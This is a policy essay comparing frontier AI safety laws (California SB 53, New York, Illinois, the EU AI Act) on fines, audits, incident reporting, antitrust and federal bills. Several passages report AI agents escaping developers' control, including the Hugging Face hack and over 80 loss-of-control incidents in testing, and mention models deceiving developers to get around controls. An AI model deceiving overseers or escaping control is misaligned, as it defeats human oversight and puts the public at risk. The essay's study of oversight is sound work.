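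| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, starts January 2027 | No, starts January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Yes, for companies that signed. Fines possible since August 2026 |

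The three American laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a core regulatory template, which began with SB 53. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

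SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company uses outsiders to assess its models. It doesn't set a minimum, so a company that used hardly any could apparently comply by saying so in the framework.

The EU leaves less of the safety evaluation to developers. Companies that sign the code must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The European Commission can also test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. None of these American state laws gives a state an equivalent power.

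Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. But the developer hires the auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and auditors hired this way in Gujarat passed 65% of readings that were over the limit. Latham & Watkins describe the audit as a check on compliance, so an auditor will mostly ask whether a company did what it promised, as Responsible Care's auditors did, and not whether its models are safe. However, Illinois also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so a careless audit may be easier to spot than one that is sent to a regulator and never read.

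### Keeping your own promises or meeting someone else's standard

SB 53 doesn't specify which standards or methods a framework must contain, but a company must follow the framework it writes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In contrast, the emissions limit for chimney owners in Gujarat didn't depend on what they had promised.

A law that requires AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones. Suppose two companies run the same biology test, get a score of 62%, and release their models without extra safeguards. One had promised to add safeguards above 60%, while the other had promised to "consider appropriate safeguards in light of the results". Only the first has broken the law.

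SB 53 also lets a company change its promises without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Vague wording helps a company even after a complaint. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. To win a case, the state would have had to prove that the critics' reading was correct.

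SB 53 creates some pressure in the other direction by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Outside graders add to this pressure by giving more credit for firm promises. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with softer commitments less than two months after SB 53 took effect. This is consistent with the incentive to soften promises, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic gave other reasons, and OpenAI had added a clause for relaxing its own requirements before the law passed.

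The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026), however, argues that disclosure changes conduct only when it is backed by enforcement and performance standards. It notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crisis and nutrition labels did not end obesity. Those examples are too strict a test, because a nutrition label can help without ending obesity.

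The American register of toxic emissions is a fairer comparison for disclosures under SB 53, though the register's effect is uncertain. The SB 53 disclosures will probably be less useful than the register, because companies that measure different things are harder to compare.

### What California has enforced so far

No fines under SB 53 are known. The law's first big test was the Hugging Face hack, which the state concluded didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

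A company can lose control of hundreds of AI agents for two and a half days without having to report it, because of how a critical safety incident is defined. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, where a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

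Legislators had considered a broader definition of an incident. Before the bill passed, they limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California State Assembly. The narrower definition excludes the most useful reports, those of near misses, which aviation collects because catastrophes are too rare to learn from.

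In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, citing older laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. A court has yet to test the state's allegations.

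California's suit against OpenAI seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 publicly. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines for the two entities would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which would probably matter more than the fines.

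If those figures are right, OpenAI had published about a third of the incidents it knew of. The unpublished ones may have been minor, but outsiders can't check that. A subpoena hasn't settled the question. The state complains that OpenAI answered mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the known incidents. Legal power to demand evidence is better than a voluntary request, but a company can still resist, at least for a while.

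Campaign groups filed a broader suit the same month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

The most detailed study of SB 53's implementation, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), also came out that month. The Carnegie report describes the law as letting companies design their own risk management and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Ten months after the law took effect, the report still treats basic questions as open, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

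The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text mostly supports this objection. A state office receives and reviews reports, but SB 53 doesn't require it to inspect companies or test models. The law protects some whistleblowers, which should help, but legislators removed contractors from that protection.

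### A fine worth eight minutes of revenue

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $185 million a day. The table compares various maximum fines with that daily revenue. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes. The table assumes a training run that cost $1 billion. The EU bases its fine on the previous year's revenue, which the table assumes was four times the $1.4 billion Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2025.

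| Rule | Maximum fine for one violation | Time Anthropic took to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| SB 53, earlier draft | $10 million | 78 minutes |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 13 hours |
| EU AI Act | $168 million | 22 hours |

The cost of compliance is a better starting point than revenue for estimating what a company gains by breaking a rule. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter despite its revenue. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 1%, or $1.85 million a day, and adding the safeguards that the framework promises would delay it by 30 days. Skipping them would gain the company about $55 million.

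Breaking a rule is profitable when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Under SB 53, the expected fine is only $1 million even if detection is certain, which would leave the company $54 million ahead. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected fine falls to $100,000.

The cap applies to each violation, and SB 53 doesn't define how to count them. If each of the 30 days counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $30 million, still less than the gain. The state would need to prove at least 56 violations for the fine to exceed the gain, and ten times as many if it caught only one offender in ten.

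The estimate is rough, because some customers might have bought the model a month later. But even if the assumed gain is far too high, SB 53's fine alone can't deter a company of Anthropic's size from breaking a promise that is expensive to keep. If the law deters anyone, it will be because an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules drives away customers and staff, or helps people who sue the company under other laws.

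### Proposals for better audits

One modest proposal is a third-party compliance review, in which outsiders check whether a company has followed its own framework. Illinois will require something like it. Reviewers need access to confidential information, which creates a security risk, and the review costs money and may damage the company's reputation. Because the review checks a company only against its own framework, a company with vague promises would pass easily.

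Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's systems, security and decision-making against industry best practice, not just the company's own criteria. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more access to confidential information. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

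The labels would be useful now, because a reader who sees that METR reviewed a report can't easily tell whether METR read one document or spent eleven weeks on site. However, the third and fourth levels aren't technically feasible yet, so any audit a company can buy today still depends partly on the company's honesty.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants of American public companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on ways for someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

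The last of these may be the most important, because an AI company that picks from a list of accredited auditors can still pick the most lenient one. Duflo and colleagues also foresaw this problem in Gujarat.

The waiting periods would be awkward in such a small field. Of the people who worked on Carnegie's report, one has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI. Several contributors to the auditing proposal work for organisations that could gain business from it, such as Apollo Research and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. This is a reason to want advice on auditing from people who won't be doing it, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

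### Who else could write the standard

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. Such a body could have expert staff and update its rules faster than a legislature could.

The main objection to such a body is that the largest companies would probably supply most of its money and expertise. They could write rules that they already meet and that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Government approval of the rules would help, provided the government has people who can tell a strict rule from a convenient one. FINRA's record suggests that the body would also have to be willing to use its sanctions.

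Governments could also license private verifiers. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a version of this in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and AI companies must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Competition would reward regulators that find cheaper and better ways to check a model.

It would also reward leniency, so the government would have to measure outcomes and take licences away from verifiers whose clients do badly. That could work for common harms such as fraud, but not for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, because a careless verifier's clients would have the same clean record as a careful one's. Some versions would also give certified companies protection in lawsuits. That would attract companies, but it would also protect those certified by lenient verifiers.

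The White House accord of September 2026, which includes a pledge to work with outside evaluators, is a weaker commitment. An accord can start at once, while a law may take years, but companies' record on the earlier White House commitments was patchy. If Congress decides that the new accord makes a law unnecessary, the public could end up worse off than with no accord. Maxwell and colleagues' model of voluntary action suggests this could happen if the public finds it hard to campaign.

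### When joint safety rules look like a cartel

Antitrust law makes some of these proposals risky for the companies. It forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition unreasonably, and an agreement to delay new models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict supply. Good intentions aren't necessarily a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures.

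The danger depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can build a weapon leaves each of them free to compete. A common minimum standard is riskier, especially if it keeps out newcomers. A joint pause is the riskiest, but companies would need one if they are right that one company pausing alone achieves little.

The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Public statements are usually weak evidence of an agreement, so the suit may well fail, but it could still discourage executives from discussing a slowdown.

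Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share tests, but they seem less likely to agree to a long pause with only guidance to rely on.

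Government supervision is one way to reduce the antitrust risk. American courts have protected some stock-exchange rules from antitrust suits because a federal agency oversaw them, so a standards body like FINRA would be safer from such suits with a regulator above it than as a purely private group. The simplest solution is for the government to make the rule itself, since companies can obey a law without making an agreement with each other.

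### Three federal bills

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The power to block models is the sanction that the state laws most obviously lack. A blocked release would cost the company in the earlier example $1.85 million a day, so a regulator could make it lose more than it gained by skipping the safeguards.

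Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. That avoids freezing today's poor understanding of AI risk into law. But without a standard, a company can't know beforehand what would get its model blocked, and a regulator that blocks one may struggle to defend its decision in court.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An outsider would then have the role that the aviation regulator has with new aircraft, whereas a release now goes ahead unless somebody stops it. The 737 MAX is a warning that approval means little if the regulator depends on the manufacturer for its information. Approval at release would also come too late to prevent some accidents, such as the Hugging Face hack, in which experimental models that OpenAI was still testing took part.

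The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could examine models before release, and a company couldn't dismiss them as it can dismiss METR. The government would need to compete with AI companies to hire evaluators, and those who spend years inside one company may adopt its views.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintentional harm that their models cause to third parties. That would raise the penalty for ordinary accidents far above $1 million without anyone having to write a technical standard. Liability would work less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it has. Anthropic warned in a securities filing, cited in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the worst AI incidents.

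The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is the strongest power in any of the three bills. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks, and it designated its first Critical model less than seven months later.
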